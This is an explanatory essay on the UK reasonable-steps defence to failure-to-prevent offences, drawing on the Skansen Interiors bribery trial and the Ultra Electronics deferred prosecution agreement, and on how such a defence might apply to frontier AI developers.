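# What a reasonable-steps defence could require of frontier AI developers

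## What a reasonable-steps defence is

A reasonable-steps defence lets a person or organisation avoid liability for a harm or an offence if they took the precautions that could reasonably be expected of them. The UK Parliament put such a defence into its bribery law in 2010, then used the same design for tax evasion in 2017 and fraud in 2023. If a frontier AI model causes serious harm, should its developer be able to use this defence, and what would the developer have to show?

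A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes define the category by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), by revenue, or by both. The harms at issue are large, such as deaths from a biological weapon that a model helped someone make, a cyberattack on essential services, or damage from a model acting outside its developer's control.

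The defence is a compromise between strict liability and the traditional English approach to corporate crime. Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm however careful it was. Sir Brian Leveson, then one of England's most senior judges, described American corporate bribery law in roughly those terms to a House of Lords committee in November 2018, in evidence that UK Parliament published: if an employee bribes, the company is automatically liable. He said English criminal law traditionally went a long way in the other direction. Prosecutors had to show that someone who effectively acted as the company, its "directing mind and will", had the guilty knowledge or intent, as the lawyer Eoin O'Shea (2019) explains in *The Bribery Act*. In a big company, that person may be far removed from whoever paid the bribe. A failure-to-prevent offence removes the need to prove that someone at the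 top had guilty knowledge or intent, but gives the company a defence if its precautions were good enough.

### The parts of the rule

Suppose a manufacturer's sales agent bribes an official to win the manufacturer a contract. Under section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, the bribe is the triggering event. A company with no anti-bribery controls commits no crime under section 7 until someone acting for it bribes. The prosecution does not have to convict the agent first, according to the official notes to the Act, but it must show that the agent would be guilty. For fraud, the Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), sets the criminal standard for that proof.

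The prosecution must also connect the agent to the company. Section 7 covers anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, whatever their job title, which can include an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. The agent must have meant to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. The Home Office explains that the fraud offence does not normally cover outside lawyers and accountants, because they provide services *to* the organisation.

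This link would be the hardest part to transfer to AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is the developer's customer and performs no services for it. A law for AI would need a different link, perhaps that the defendant trained or released the model.

Once the prosecution has proved the bribe and the link, the company must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its procedures were more likely than not good enough. This standard is lower than the one the prosecution must meet, but the burden of proof still decides close cases. A careful company loses if it cannot show what it did or why.

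Finally, the defence depends on timing. Under both the Criminal Finances Act 2017, which covers tax evasion, and the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which covers fraud, the court looks at the procedures in place when the underlying crime happened. Section 7 of the Bribery Act has no such wording, but the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, reads it the same way in its November 2025 guidance on compliance programmes. Fixes made afterwards therefore cannot establish the defence, though they can influence whether prosecutors bring a case at all. Old precautions may not be enough either, as the Home Office warns that a court may find a risk assessment unfit for purpose if nobody had reviewed it recently enough.

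For an AI developer, the date on which its precautions are judged could matter a great deal. Months may pass between a model's release and its misuse, and a precaution that was sensible at release may seem inadequate by then. Under a statute that copied the British wording, a court would probably assess the precautions as of the date of the misuse.

### Three British wordings

The three offences share this structure and differ in ways that change who can use the defence and how.

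| | *Bribery Act 2010*, section 7 | *Criminal Finances Act 2017*, sections 45 and 46 | *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, section 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering crime | Bribing another person | Facilitating the evasion of UK or foreign tax | A listed fraud offence, such as false accounting |
| Intended benefit | Business, or a business advantage, for the company | No separate requirement | A benefit to the organisation or, in some cases, its clients |
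| Size of organisation | Any | Any | Large only |
| Precautions that give a defence | "Adequate procedures" | Procedures "reasonable in all the circumstances" | Procedures "reasonable in all the circumstances" |
| Can having no procedures be a defence? | No express provision | Yes, if it was unreasonable to expect any | Yes, if it was unreasonable to expect any |

The newest offence, failure to prevent fraud, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024). It applies to large organisations, defined as those that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. Benefiting the organisation need not be the fraudster's main aim. In one of the Home Office's examples, a salesperson mis-sells to earn commission.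 Because the commission depends on the company's sales, a court can infer that the salesperson also intended to benefit the company.

The express defence for having no procedures is narrow and is meant to spare businesses that face almost no risk of the crime in question. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, gave the example of a firm with no money-laundering controls in a sector where the danger is negligible, as the law firm DWF noted in *Failure to prevent offences* (2022). But a business generally has to assess its risk before it can know that the risk is so low. The Home Office says it will rarely be reasonable not to have carried out even a risk assessment, and that an organisation which decides against a precaution should record the decision and the name and position of whoever authorised it. A frontier developer therefore seems unlikely to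 be able to rely on this part of the defence.

### "Adequate" or "reasonable"

Under the Bribery Act's wording, the defence only matters after somebody has bribed, and by then the company's procedures have failed to stop a bribe. As DWF describes the difficulty for companies under investigation, the bribe seems to make the procedures inadequate by definition, which would make the defence unavailable.

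In 2015 a court came close to reasoning like this when it approved Standard Bank's deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), a deal in which prosecutors suspend a case while the company pays a penalty and meets conditions. The court observed that the bank had anti-bribery measures, but that "these measures did not prevent the suggested predicate offence". O'Shea thinks the court almost certainly did not mean this as a ruling on whether the measures were adequate. He blames the DPA system, in which companies have usually conceded the point before they reach a judge, so nobody argues it properly.

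While the Bribery Bill was before Parliament, the government resisted an amendment to replace "adequate" with "reasonable". In a later Lords debate, Baroness Bowles of Berkhamsted recalled that "reasonable in all circumstances" had seemed too high a standard at the time, because it referred to *all* circumstances, and that "adequate" had seemed a lower one (Hansard, *Bribery Act 2010*, 2021). By 2018, many company lawyers had come to fear that "adequate" was the stricter standard.

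Lord Saville, a former senior judge who chaired the Lords committee reviewing the Act, suggested to Leveson that a court would in practice read "adequate" as "reasonable in all the circumstances". Leveson replied that he thought exactly the same and was "very happy to adopt your articulation". He added that nobody had ever argued the point in front of him. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service, told the same committee that "adequate" was no higher a test than "reasonable", but he wanted to keep "adequate" because he thought business people and juries could understand it easily.

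The committee saw no need to amend section 7 in its March 2019 report. It asked the government to state in its guidance that "adequate" meant nothing more stringent than "reasonable in all the circumstances", and it preferred the word "reasonable" for any future offence. In its *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee on the Bribery Act 2010* (2019), the Ministry of Justice was lukewarm about changing the guidance. But it agreed on the substance, saying that a company with reasonable procedures was very unlikely to lose the defence because they had failed once. Parliament then chose "reasonable" for the 2023 fraud offence.

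None of this binds a court, since Leveson was answering a committee's question and ministers do not decide what statutes mean. But the reading he accepted is much the better one, because a defence that the triggering event automatically defeated could never succeed. The Ministry of Justice's official guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, describes the defence as a full one even where a particular case of bribery has occurred. The Law Commission, which had proposed a version of the offence before the Act, also expected good systems to fail sometimes. It gave the example of an employee who neglects an anti-bribery task because he is distracted by looking for another job, which need not mean that anything is wrong with the company's system.

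If "adequate" does mean "reasonable", someone still has to decide what was reasonable. O'Shea points out that the standard is objective, so the company's conduct is compared in some way with generally accepted good practice, and its own belief that it did enough is not decisive. A jury might have to weigh the expected costs and benefits of particular measures the company could have taken, with the help of expert witnesses. That is manageable in a trade with long-established practices, but it would be much harder in frontier AI, where developers' practices are recent and change quickly, and a court might have only a handful of companies to compare.

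### The six principles

Parliament left the detail to official guidance. For bribery and fraud alike, the guidance rests on six principles, which the SFO also uses when it considers whether a defence is likely to succeed:

- **Proportionate procedures:** controls that fit the organisation's risks, size and complexity, and that it puts into practice.
- **Top-level commitment:** leaders who commit themselves to prevention and build a culture that never accepts the offence.
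- **Risk assessment:** a documented and regularly updated account of how the offence could happen.
- **Due diligence:** checks, in proportion to the risk, on the people who act for the organisation.
- **Communication:** training and messages that make the rules understood throughout the organisation.
- **Monitoring and review:** checks on how well the procedures work, and improvements where they fall short.

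The two sets of guidance differ a little. The risk assessment should be "periodic" for bribery and "dynamic" for fraud, and the fraud guidance adds that the organisation should learn from investigations, whistleblowers and its own sector.

Following the principles does not guarantee a defence. The Home Office says its guidance is not a safe harbour, a term for conduct that the law treats as automatically sufficient. Even strict compliance may fall short if a business has not dealt with an unusual risk it faces. A business can also depart from the suggested procedures and still persuade a court that its own were reasonable.

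Businesses would like more certainty than this. The Lords committee asked for guidance with more examples, including procedures likely to give small and medium-sized companies a good defence. The Ministry of Justice refused, arguing that circumstances vary too much and that it was not for government or prosecutors to say what would probably work. It said companies should consult their own advisers. Under an AI statute on the same pattern, developers could likewise learn the headings in advance but not whether a given set of tests or security controls would satisfy a court.

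### A defence and a duty

Some laws impose a positive duty to take reasonable steps. Financial regulation imposes this duty on senior managers for the parts of a bank they run. Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires those who handle personal data to have "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep it secure. These duties are worded much like the failure-to-prevent offences, and courts and regulators ask many of the same factual questions, such as what the defendant knew and which precautions were available. The legal structure differs in two important respects.

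A duty applies all the time, so a regulator can act against a bank manager for poor supervision, or against a company for poor security, before anyone has lost money or data, although in practice an incident often draws its attention. The bribery defence applies only after someone has committed bribery. This difference is important for AI because no fine or compensation could put right some of the harms in question, and a rule that applies only afterwards can prevent them only through deterrence.

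The burden of proof usually differs too. An authority that alleges a breach of duty ordinarily has to prove that the defendant's steps fell short of what was reasonable, whereas a company relying on the defence to a failure-to-prevent offence has to prove that its procedures were good enough. So when the evidence is evenly balanced, a defendant can avoid a penalty for breach of duty, while a company that acted in the same way can fail to prove the defence. A bank manager's victory over a regulator therefore helps show what counts as reasonable, but it does not show that an AI developer with a similar record could prove the defence.

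## Skansen Interiors: a small company's bribery defence before a jury

Skansen Interiors, a London firm that refurbished offices, appears to be the only company to have argued the section 7 defence at a full trial. In February 2018 a jury at Southwark Crown Court rejected the defence and convicted the company of failing to prevent bribery.

Skansen's staff of about 30 worked in a single open-plan room. In 2013 the company won two refurbishment contracts, together worth £6 million, through the property company DTZ. Its managing director, Stephen Banks, had bribed Graham Deakin, a project manager at DTZ, for confidential information, as Construction Enquirer reported in *Construction boss and developer jailed for contracts bribery* (2018). Deakin received £10,000 in two payments, and Banks promised him another £29,000.

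The fullest public account of the case is *The jury is out on compliance*, by CMS, the law firm that defended Skansen. According to CMS, the money went to a separate company, which invoiced Skansen for site surveys, drawings and consultancy that it never supplied. When someone asked why these invoices counted as costs of the two projects, senior managers told the accounts team to move them to an unrelated code for overseas subsistence.

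In January 2014 a new chief executive, Ian Pigden-Bennett, arrived. Banks told him about the arrangement, claimed it was legitimate and said that £29,000 was still due. Pigden-Bennett was suspicious and began an internal investigation. He also found that the company had no anti-bribery policy, so he introduced one, emailed it to all staff and had them confirm that they would comply. Banks confirmed, but a few days later he tried to put the £29,000 payment through, and the company stopped it.

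Pigden-Bennett dismissed Banks in March 2014 and reported the suspected bribery to the National Crime Agency and the City of London Police. He said in MLex's *Skansen was charged with bribery in UK despite self-reporting, former CEO says* (2018) that he had told the company he would resign if it did not report. Skansen, which stopped trading that spring, helped the police extensively and gave them confidential legal advice that it could have withheld. In March 2017, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) charged the company under section 7.

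### The evidence at trial

Banks and Deakin pleaded guilty, so the two-day trial was mostly about Skansen's procedures. The company mainly argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate ones. Its office was smaller than the courtroom, and it worked almost entirely in and around London. Its lawyers said it was common sense not to pay bribes, and that staff did not need a detailed policy to tell them so.

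Skansen could also point the jury to some general precautions. For years its policies had required staff to deal ethically, openly and honestly with third parties, and a laminated A3 copy of one policy hung on the office walls. A junior finance clerk gave evidence that the company's ethos was one of honesty. Invoices needed several approvals before payment. The refurbishment contracts prohibited bribery and allowed termination for it. The company had also stopped the largest of the three payments.

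The prosecution answered that none of this dealt specifically with bribery. The Bribery Act had come into force in July 2011, before the bribes, and Skansen had not issued a new policy or even a reminder to staff in response. It had not trained them on the warning signs or named anyone as responsible for preventing bribery. The general policies were on the company's servers, but nobody had checked whether staff had read them.

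Skansen also had few records, made at the time, of any effort to build the honest culture it described. This mattered because the company had the burden of proof. Its managers might have talked to staff about bribery quite often, but by 2018 that would have been hard to prove.

The invoice approvals were probably the most substantial control Skansen had, and they failed because senior managers involved in the bribery approved the invoices themselves. Someone noticed a problem with the coding, but the company had no documented way to raise a concern without going through senior management. CMS says the prosecution did not rely heavily on this gap, but it looks like one of the most serious in the case, since a written policy alone would probably not have stopped Banks, who agreed to one in 2014 and broke it within days.

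Skansen's lawyers argued that no further reasonable steps could have stopped a rogue individual as senior as Banks, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction* (2018). The argument has some force, but a chief executive who asked questions did stop the third payment, so Banks was not beyond anyone's control. Even if better procedures would also have failed, that does not obviously prove that the company's own were adequate.

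The stopped payment helped Skansen less than it might seem because, as Simmons & Simmons point out, it tended to show that the procedures had been inadequate before Pigden-Bennett arrived. Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) reports that prosecutors also treated his new policy as an acceptance that the earlier arrangements were deficient. A company needs to fix its procedures promptly after an incident, but the fix can become evidence against its earlier procedures.

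The argument from common sense looks weaker after Banks's sentencing. The judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison that April, but accepted in mitigation that he had not at first realised the payments were inappropriate, as CMS reported in *Individuals sentenced following the first contested corporate bribery prosecution* (2018). This is hard to reconcile with the defence's own evidence that emails showed Banks knew he had to avoid bribery. But if the judge was right, even the managing director could have used some training on what counts as a bribe.

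### A verdict without reasons

The jury found Skansen guilty on 21 February 2018. The company had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment. According to the memorandum on the Act that the Ministry of Justice prepared for Parliament's later review, she made clear that she would have imposed a financial penalty if the company had been able to pay.

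The verdict shows that Skansen failed to persuade the jury that its procedures, taken together, were more likely than not adequate. English juries do not explain their verdicts, so we do not know which gaps mattered. The jury might have acquitted if Skansen had sent its staff a one-page bribery policy in 2011 and kept the email. Or it might have thought that invoice controls which two or three managers could override could not be adequate, whatever policies went with them. The judge did not comment on what adequate procedures would have looked like either, so later courts have no reasoning to follow or reject.

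Lawyers have therefore drawn most of their lessons from the arguments in the case, largely as one side reported them. Ashurst, in *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence*, openly relies on summaries published by Skansen's solicitors, CMS. CMS had an interest in presenting its client sympathetically, and its list of the defence evidence is longer and more vivid than its account of the prosecution's case. But it also sets out the prosecution's criticisms in detail, and it had little reason to exaggerate them. Those criticisms are a fair guide to what a prosecutor will look for, but they do not show what a jury will require.

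CMS concludes that a non-specific policy and ordinary accounting controls will not be enough even for the smallest company. That seems a reasonable reading of one verdict, although another jury could disagree. The lesson is modest because Skansen had so little in place, and for the same reason Simmons & Simmons think the case gives little guidance on where the threshold lies. Jonathan Pickworth, a partner at the law firm White & Case, told the Law Gazette that there was "not much to draw from the verdict" except that the requirement applies to companies of every size.

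Within a month of the verdict, Camilla de Silva, the SFO's joint head of bribery and corruption, cited the case as a reminder of the "high bar" that a company must reach. But a company with no anti-bribery policy, training or responsible manager would fail under a lenient standard too, so the verdict does not show that the bar is high.

Lord Thomas of Gresford, who sat on the Lords committee that reviewed the Act, welcomed leaving the question to a jury because a jury applies "the standards of the ordinary citizen, not the standards of the City", meaning London's financial district (Hansard). An industry with lax habits cannot then rely on those habits as its defence. This would be a safeguard in AI, where a few developers largely set their own practices. But the developers would learn very little from each other's trials, and with so few companies there might not be many trials.

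### Prosecuting a company that reported itself

Many lawyers were more surprised by the decision to prosecute than by the verdict. Pigden-Bennett told MLex that without the company's report the police would never have known about the bribery. "Is it really in the public interest to encourage people not to report now?" he asked. Any company with poor procedures that reports a bribe it has found may expose itself to a charge it has no defence to.

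The CPS considered settling the case with a DPA but decided against it because Skansen was dormant and could not pay a penalty. Pigden-Bennett said the company had offered to accept any conditions of an agreement, or to have itself struck off the register. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, thought a conviction unsurprising for a company without anti-bribery procedures, but saw no point in prosecuting a dormant one. They warned that the case would discourage some companies from reporting.

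Small companies had particular reason to worry. A year earlier, a court had approved a DPA for Rolls-Royce with a 50% discount on its penalty, although the company had not reported its own wrongdoing. CMS suggested that smaller firms are more likely to face prosecution because they cannot argue that a conviction would lead to many job losses or damage the wider economy. The Ministry of Justice told the Lords committee in 2019 that the government had never expected small and medium-sized firms to be the main focus of enforcement.

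The prosecution told the court that a conviction would "send a message" to the industry about the importance of adequate procedures. A CPS spokeswoman told MLex that bribery is corrosive at any scale. Neither statement explains why this company was a suitable example.

The Ministry of Justice's memorandum gives a better reply. Skansen's turnover in 2012 was £17.5 million, so it was a more substantial business than the picture of one small room suggests. Its parent company took over its trading activity and balance sheet, and kept Skansen in existence to honour warranties on past work. The parent could therefore benefit commercially from those warranties without any liability for the crime. The judge, who had earlier questioned the use of public money on the case, said the prosecution was appropriate.

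The memorandum appears to misdate the charge. It gives the year as 2014 and says the company stopped trading afterwards, which would suggest that the group moved the business out of the prosecutors' reach. Pigden-Bennett's account puts the charge in March 2017, almost three years after trading stopped, and Ashurst attributes the dormancy to financial difficulties. The memorandum's general point is still a good one, because if dormancy protected a company from prosecution, a corporate group could move its business elsewhere and leave the liability with a shell.

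But this reply only deals with dormancy, and the objection about reporting still seems largely right. Self-reporting had never guaranteed leniency, and the SFO had already prosecuted the construction consultancy Sweett Group over conduct that the company had brought to its attention. But the SFO had concluded that Sweett was not co-operating enough, a complaint nobody made about Skansen. It is less clear whether the prosecution deterred other companies from reporting, because the critics were making predictions within weeks of the verdict. Pigden-Bennett said he would still report misconduct.

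Prosecutors have since tried to make reporting more attractive. Joint guidance from the CPS and the SFO now lists self-reporting, remediation and co-operation as factors against prosecution for all corporate offences (Kingsley Napley, 2025). The SFO has also given company boards a direct line to its head of legal services to speed up settlement talks, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. On the same day, the government said it would go ahead with plans to pay whistleblowers, which would make silence riskier for companies.

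But a report, like fixes made after the crime, can only influence the decision to prosecute, and an AI law modelled on this one would have the same weakness. A developer may be the only one who can tell from its records that its model helped someone commit a crime, but reporting this would not protect it if its precautions had been poor.

### The next possible test

The defence may be tested at trial for a second time in 2027. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged United Insurance Brokers Limited, a UK broker, with failing to prevent bribery in Ecuador between October 2013 and March 2016. No court has yet tested the allegations (SFO, *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*, 2025). The broker received $6.2 million in commission for arranging reinsurance for state insurers, and allegedly passed $3 million of it to US intermediaries. The SFO says the intermediaries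 paid bribes to win the contracts, which were worth $38 million.

The court has set the United Insurance Brokers trial for June 2027, according to MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*. If the case is contested, it will be the first SFO prosecution for this offence that a jury has heard, since the CPS prosecuted Skansen.

The case would test the defence in a more typical setting than Skansen's, since outside agents in an international business allegedly paid the bribes. A jury might have to consider how far a company must check the people it hires abroad, and how closely it must watch what they do with its money. It would judge procedures from more than eleven years earlier, so the broker's records could matter more than Skansen's did. But the broker could plead guilty, or contest whether anyone paid a bribe. If the jury does consider adequate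 procedures, it will again give no reasons, so any detailed guidance would have to come from the judge's directions or an appeal.

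## Ultra Electronics: how prosecutors judge a large company's procedures

Until the United Insurance Brokers trial, the best evidence of how the authorities judge a large company's anti-bribery procedures comes from companies that settled. One unusually well-documented example is Ultra Electronics, a British defence and aerospace group that had more than 4,000 staff at the time of the bribery. On 1 May 2026 it entered a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) with the SFO over three failures to prevent bribery in Oman and Algeria. Unlike Skansen, Ultra had written anti-bribery policies, and the published documents explain in some detail what was wrong with them.

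### Why most cases end in a settlement

A DPA starts with a criminal charge, which the prosecutor immediately suspends. If the company keeps to the agreed conditions for the agreement's term, three years in Ultra's case, the prosecutor drops the charge. If it does not, the prosecution can resume. Under the Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the facts Ultra signed would then count as admissions. A judge must approve the agreement at two hearings, the first private and the second public. When he approved Ultra's, Hilliard (2026) explained in *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd* that a DPA must be in the interests of justice and its terms must be fair, reasonable and proportionate.

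In the first ten years of the Bribery Act, courts convicted only two companies of failing to prevent bribery, one of them Skansen. The SFO agreed five DPAs for the same offence, according to Macfarlanes' *Bribery Act 2010 10 years in numbers*, which suggests that the offence may be most useful to prosecutors as leverage for these deals. Ultra's DPA was the SFO's thirteenth for any offence, according to Warlow's *SFO announces deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics*, and its first in five years, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026).

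Both sides have reasons to settle. A company that goes to trial has hardly any precedent to show which defence would succeed. If it settles, it avoids a conviction that could make it lose public contracts, and it can get a bigger discount on its penalty than it would for pleading guilty. The prosecutor avoids the risk of losing. The SFO's prosecution of London Mining, for example, collapsed in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *The Top White-Collar Crime Cases In 2026* (2026). A DPA can also require a company to reform its compliance programme and report on it for years, which a court could not order after a conviction.

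The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) openly encourages settlements. In its *SFO Cooperation Guidance* (2025), it promises to invite a company to negotiate if the company reports itself promptly and co-operates fully, "unless exceptional circumstances apply". It does not expect the company to investigate fully before reporting. Since an update on 13 October 2026, a company's lawyers can also discuss a possible report with the SFO's Director of Legal Services without naming their client.

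WilmerHale's *UK SFO Offers Companies Early Dialogue but the Self-Reporting Dilemma Remains* (2026) welcomes the change but doubts that it will persuade many companies. A company cannot undo a report, and the SFO decides only afterwards whether it was prompt enough. A company that stays silent may never face an investigation, and if it does, it can still get a DPA through exemplary co-operation. Anonymity is of limited help, because the company will get only a vague answer unless it gives details that may identify it.

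### The bribes in Oman and Algeria

Ultra accepted the account of its conduct in the *Statement of Facts* from the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). Several key points in that account are inferences that both the SFO and the company accept. None of the individuals involved has admitted wrongdoing, some deny it, and the SFO has decided not to charge any of them.

Ultra was bidding for an airport technology contract in Oman worth £150 million to £200 million. From late 2009, its staff discussed paying 800,000 Omani rial (about £1.3 million) for a "third man" who could influence the award. Ultra and a local partner won the contract in July 2011. In spring 2012, a divisional managing director adapted a consultancy agreement that the group had used elsewhere and circulated a draft that named the consultant as "ZZZZ". An Omani company's name later replaced the letters, and the company's main owner received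 the full 800,000 rial in a personal bank account. The SFO and Ultra agree that staff intended some or all of the money to reach an official.

Two people raised concerns, but the joint venture paid all three invoices. In October 2011, Ultra's company secretary was reviewing a background check on the local partner and asked the same managing director how he knew that the partner had dealt ethically with the Omani government. He replied, "I don't!" The following April, the joint venture's project director heard that the consultant's invoice was coming and wrote that "this does not sit comfortably with me", but proposed discussing it in person rather than by email.

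In Algeria, a senior executive pursued one contract at Algiers airport and another for a government digital certificate system. The executive arranged for an overseas partner's affiliate to promise local agents large commissions, including 30% of the airport contract's net value. The SFO and Ultra agree that these commissions were meant to pay off senior officials. The executive also sent the agents roughly £40,000, some of it from a personal bank account, and bought an iPhone for an official who had supplied tender documents outside the normal process. Ultra won neither contract, and the main contractor at the airport blamed the loss there on an "extremely high quotation and arrogant attitude".

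### Four faults in Ultra's procedures

Ultra's most basic fault was having no formal process for assessing its bribery risks, whether from the countries it worked in or from its use of agents and joint ventures. Risk assessment is one of the six principles in the official guidance, and the other controls depend on it because a company that has not worked out where bribery is likely has no good way to decide which agents to check closely.

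Ultra's rules for joint ventures and agents were also thin. It first issued guidelines on joint ventures in February 2012, about six months after setting up the one in Oman. The guidelines initially stated that the Bribery Act covered only ventures in which Ultra held a majority, but Ultra removed that line the following month. Even after that, according to the Serious Fraud Office, the company's two policies on joint ventures "lacked detail", and its policy on agents was "generic". This mattered because joint ventures were central to the bribery. The Omani venture paid the consultant, and the executive in Algeria was running another venture, half-owned by Ultra, while also working for Ultra.

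The third fault was that staff bypassed the controls Ultra had. Its policy required an approval form for every bid, but no final form for the Oman bid has been found, and the certificates contract had only an incomplete draft. For the airport in Algiers, staff completed the form months after the bid and wrote that Ultra would appoint no agent, although Ultra had already carried out limited checks on the agents involved. Each business unit was also supposed to keep an up-to-date list of its agents, but Ultra did not monitor these lists properly.

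The fourth fault was an outdated threshold. Ultra's policy called for more extensive checks on agents in "high" risk countries, defined as those scoring 4 or less out of 10 on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. Algeria scored 2.9 in 2011, so it was high risk. In 2012 Transparency International began scoring countries out of 100, and Algeria got 34. Ultra didn't change its threshold of 4, so Algeria became "low" risk. Ultra re-issued the policy in March 2013 without fixing the error, which was still there when the executive engaged the Algerian agents in 2016. An AI developer that ties its precautions to a benchmark score could make the same mistake when the benchmark changes.

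This error may not have made much difference to the outcome. More extensive checks might have revealed problems with the agents, but the executive seems to have been willing to ignore bad results. In November 2016 the executive told one agent that his company had failed due diligence checks, and proposed to cut his fee from $4 million to $400,000 rather than drop him. The missing approvals look more serious. Ultra had a rule that should have brought each bid to the attention of someone outside the team, but apparently nobody noticed or minded when the form did not arrive. In Oman, as at Skansen, some of the people arranging the payments were senior enough to get round the controls.

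### How the SFO calculated the penalty

The penalty in a DPA must be broadly comparable to the fine a court would impose after a guilty plea, so the SFO followed the sentencing guideline for bribery. The calculation starts with a figure for harm, which is normally the gross profit the company made or hoped to make. For the two Algerian bids, this was £1.461 million. For Oman, the SFO added the expected profits on the contract and related deals to Ultra's share of the consultant's fees and reached £5.329 million. Ultra reported a loss of £31.8 million on the Omani contract, but the guideline also counts intended gains.

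The SFO then multiplied the harm by 300%, the guideline's starting point for a company with high culpability. It put Ultra in this category because the offending involved the corruption of government officials and went on for a sustained period. The guideline also treats "some effort" to prevent bribery as a sign of lower culpability, even if the effort falls short of a defence. The SFO accepted that Ultra had made some effort, but Hilliard recorded that this one factor was not enough to move the company to a lower category.

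| Step | Oman | Algeria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | £5,329,000 | £1,461,000 | £6,790,000 |
| After the 300% multiplier | £15,987,000 | £4,383,000 | £20,370,000 |
| After a 45% discount for admissions and co-operation | £8,792,850 | £2,410,650 | £11,203,500 |
| After a further 10% off because the offences overlapped | £7,913,565 | £2,169,585 | £10,083,150 |

A company that pleads guilty can usually expect a discount of one third, while judges have allowed 50% in DPAs where the company's co-operation was extraordinary or exemplary. Ultra got 45% because it reported the Algerian conduct in March 2018 and co-operated for years, but did not tell the SFO about Oman until July 2022. A 50% discount would have saved it about £917,000 more, and a one-third discount would have made the penalty about £12.2 million.

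Ultra also had to pay the SFO's costs of £4.8 million, bringing the total to nearly £15 million. It had no profits to hand over. Hilliard was satisfied that the fine would have a real economic impact on the company, as the guideline requires. This is debatable, because the penalty was less than 2% of the group's annual revenue at the time of the bribery. The possible loss of defence contracts after a conviction was probably a bigger threat.

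### Credit for reform after the event

Ultra's reforms after the bribery could not give it a defence, but they helped it get the agreement. The SFO had first invited Ultra to negotiate in February 2021, over Algeria alone. Late in the talks, Ultra disclosed the Omani payments and said its internal investigation in 2015 had found no evidence of bribery. The SFO did not accept this reading of the material and withdrew from the talks in November 2022.

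By then the investment firm Advent had bought the company. Advent replaced the board and senior management, and Ultra appointed a chief compliance officer and sharply reduced its use of agents and other intermediaries. Ultra also commissioned a law firm to review its compliance programme and carried out every recommendation. Its new solicitors investigated the Omani payments again and gave their findings to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). According to the SFO's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, talks resumed only after these changes in ownership, structure and leadership.

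The SFO's case for a settlement shows that a weak compliance programme can count both for and against a company. The SFO listed the ineffectiveness of Ultra's old programme as a reason to prosecute, but it also gave Ultra credit for having had a programme at all and for having since overhauled it. Hilliard gave particular weight to Ultra now being "effectively a different entity". He also considered the benefit of encouraging companies to report themselves, and the risk that a conviction would hurt innocent employees and the UK's defence industry.

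It is hard to tell how much of this credit Ultra earned by reforming its procedures and how much by changing owners. A company that kept its owners and managers could introduce the same controls and still struggle to call itself a different entity. An AI developer still run by its founders might be in this position.

The credit also applies only to past conduct. The agreement requires Ultra to send the SFO annual reports on its anti-bribery programme, but it states that the new controls will not provide an "automatic statutory defence" if someone pays another bribe. A favourable comment from the SFO on a report does not count as approval of the programme either.

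### The SFO's guidance on compliance programmes

In November 2025 the SFO published guidance on how it evaluates compliance programmes. The 2020 version was largely an internal tool for case teams and followed the timeline of a case, according to Slaughter and May's *SFO turns the spotlight on corporate compliance programmes*. The new version sets out six occasions when the SFO may need to assess a programme.

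| Occasion | What the SFO considers |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to prosecute | How effective and proactive the programme was at the time of the offence, and is at the time of charge |
| Deciding whether to offer a DPA | The same qualities at the time of the offence, of the report and of the agreement |
| Setting the terms of a DPA, or appointing an outside monitor | Which changes would be proportionate and make the programme robust |
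| Assessing the defence for bribery | Whether procedures were adequate at the time of the bribe |
| Assessing the defence for fraud | Whether procedures were reasonable at the time of the fraud, or whether it was reasonable to have none |
| Sentencing | How effective the systems were, how much effort went into them, and what the company saved by not having better ones |

Ultra's programme had failed by the standard of 2012 and 2016, and had improved enough by 2026 to support a settlement.

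To assess a programme, the SFO can ask the company for documents and interviews, or use its legal powers to compel them. It can also interview suspects about compliance. It says that a programme must not be a "paper exercise" and that having policies and controls does not make it effective. Its investigators try to work out how policies affect what staff do.

The SFO also says that isolated failures "do not inevitably mean" that a programme is ineffective or that procedures were inadequate, so a single bribe need not defeat the defence. The SFO looks at whether the company had protected its controls against people trying to get round them. Its example is an approval process backed by a system, such as periodic audits, for checking that staff have obtained the approvals they need. Ultra had an approval process but apparently no system for checking that staff followed it. Its failures were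 also not isolated, since the approval process broke down on all three bids.

The guidance is less helpful about what a good programme contains. *New UK SFO guidance on evaluating corporate compliance programmes*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, calls the guidance a missed opportunity to give companies clear, practical steps, and predicts that they will keep turning to American and French guidance. The SFO itself refers companies with links to the United States to the Department of Justice's three questions: whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources, and whether it works in practice.

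### A defence that nobody argued

Ultra conceded that its procedures were inadequate, so the SFO never had to defend its criticisms of them in court. Hilliard heard no witnesses and made no findings of fact against any individual. He decided whether the settlement was in the interests of justice, and did not have to decide whether a company with only some of these faults could have kept its defence. We do not know, for example, whether the defence would have failed if Ultra's only mistake had been the one about Algeria's score.

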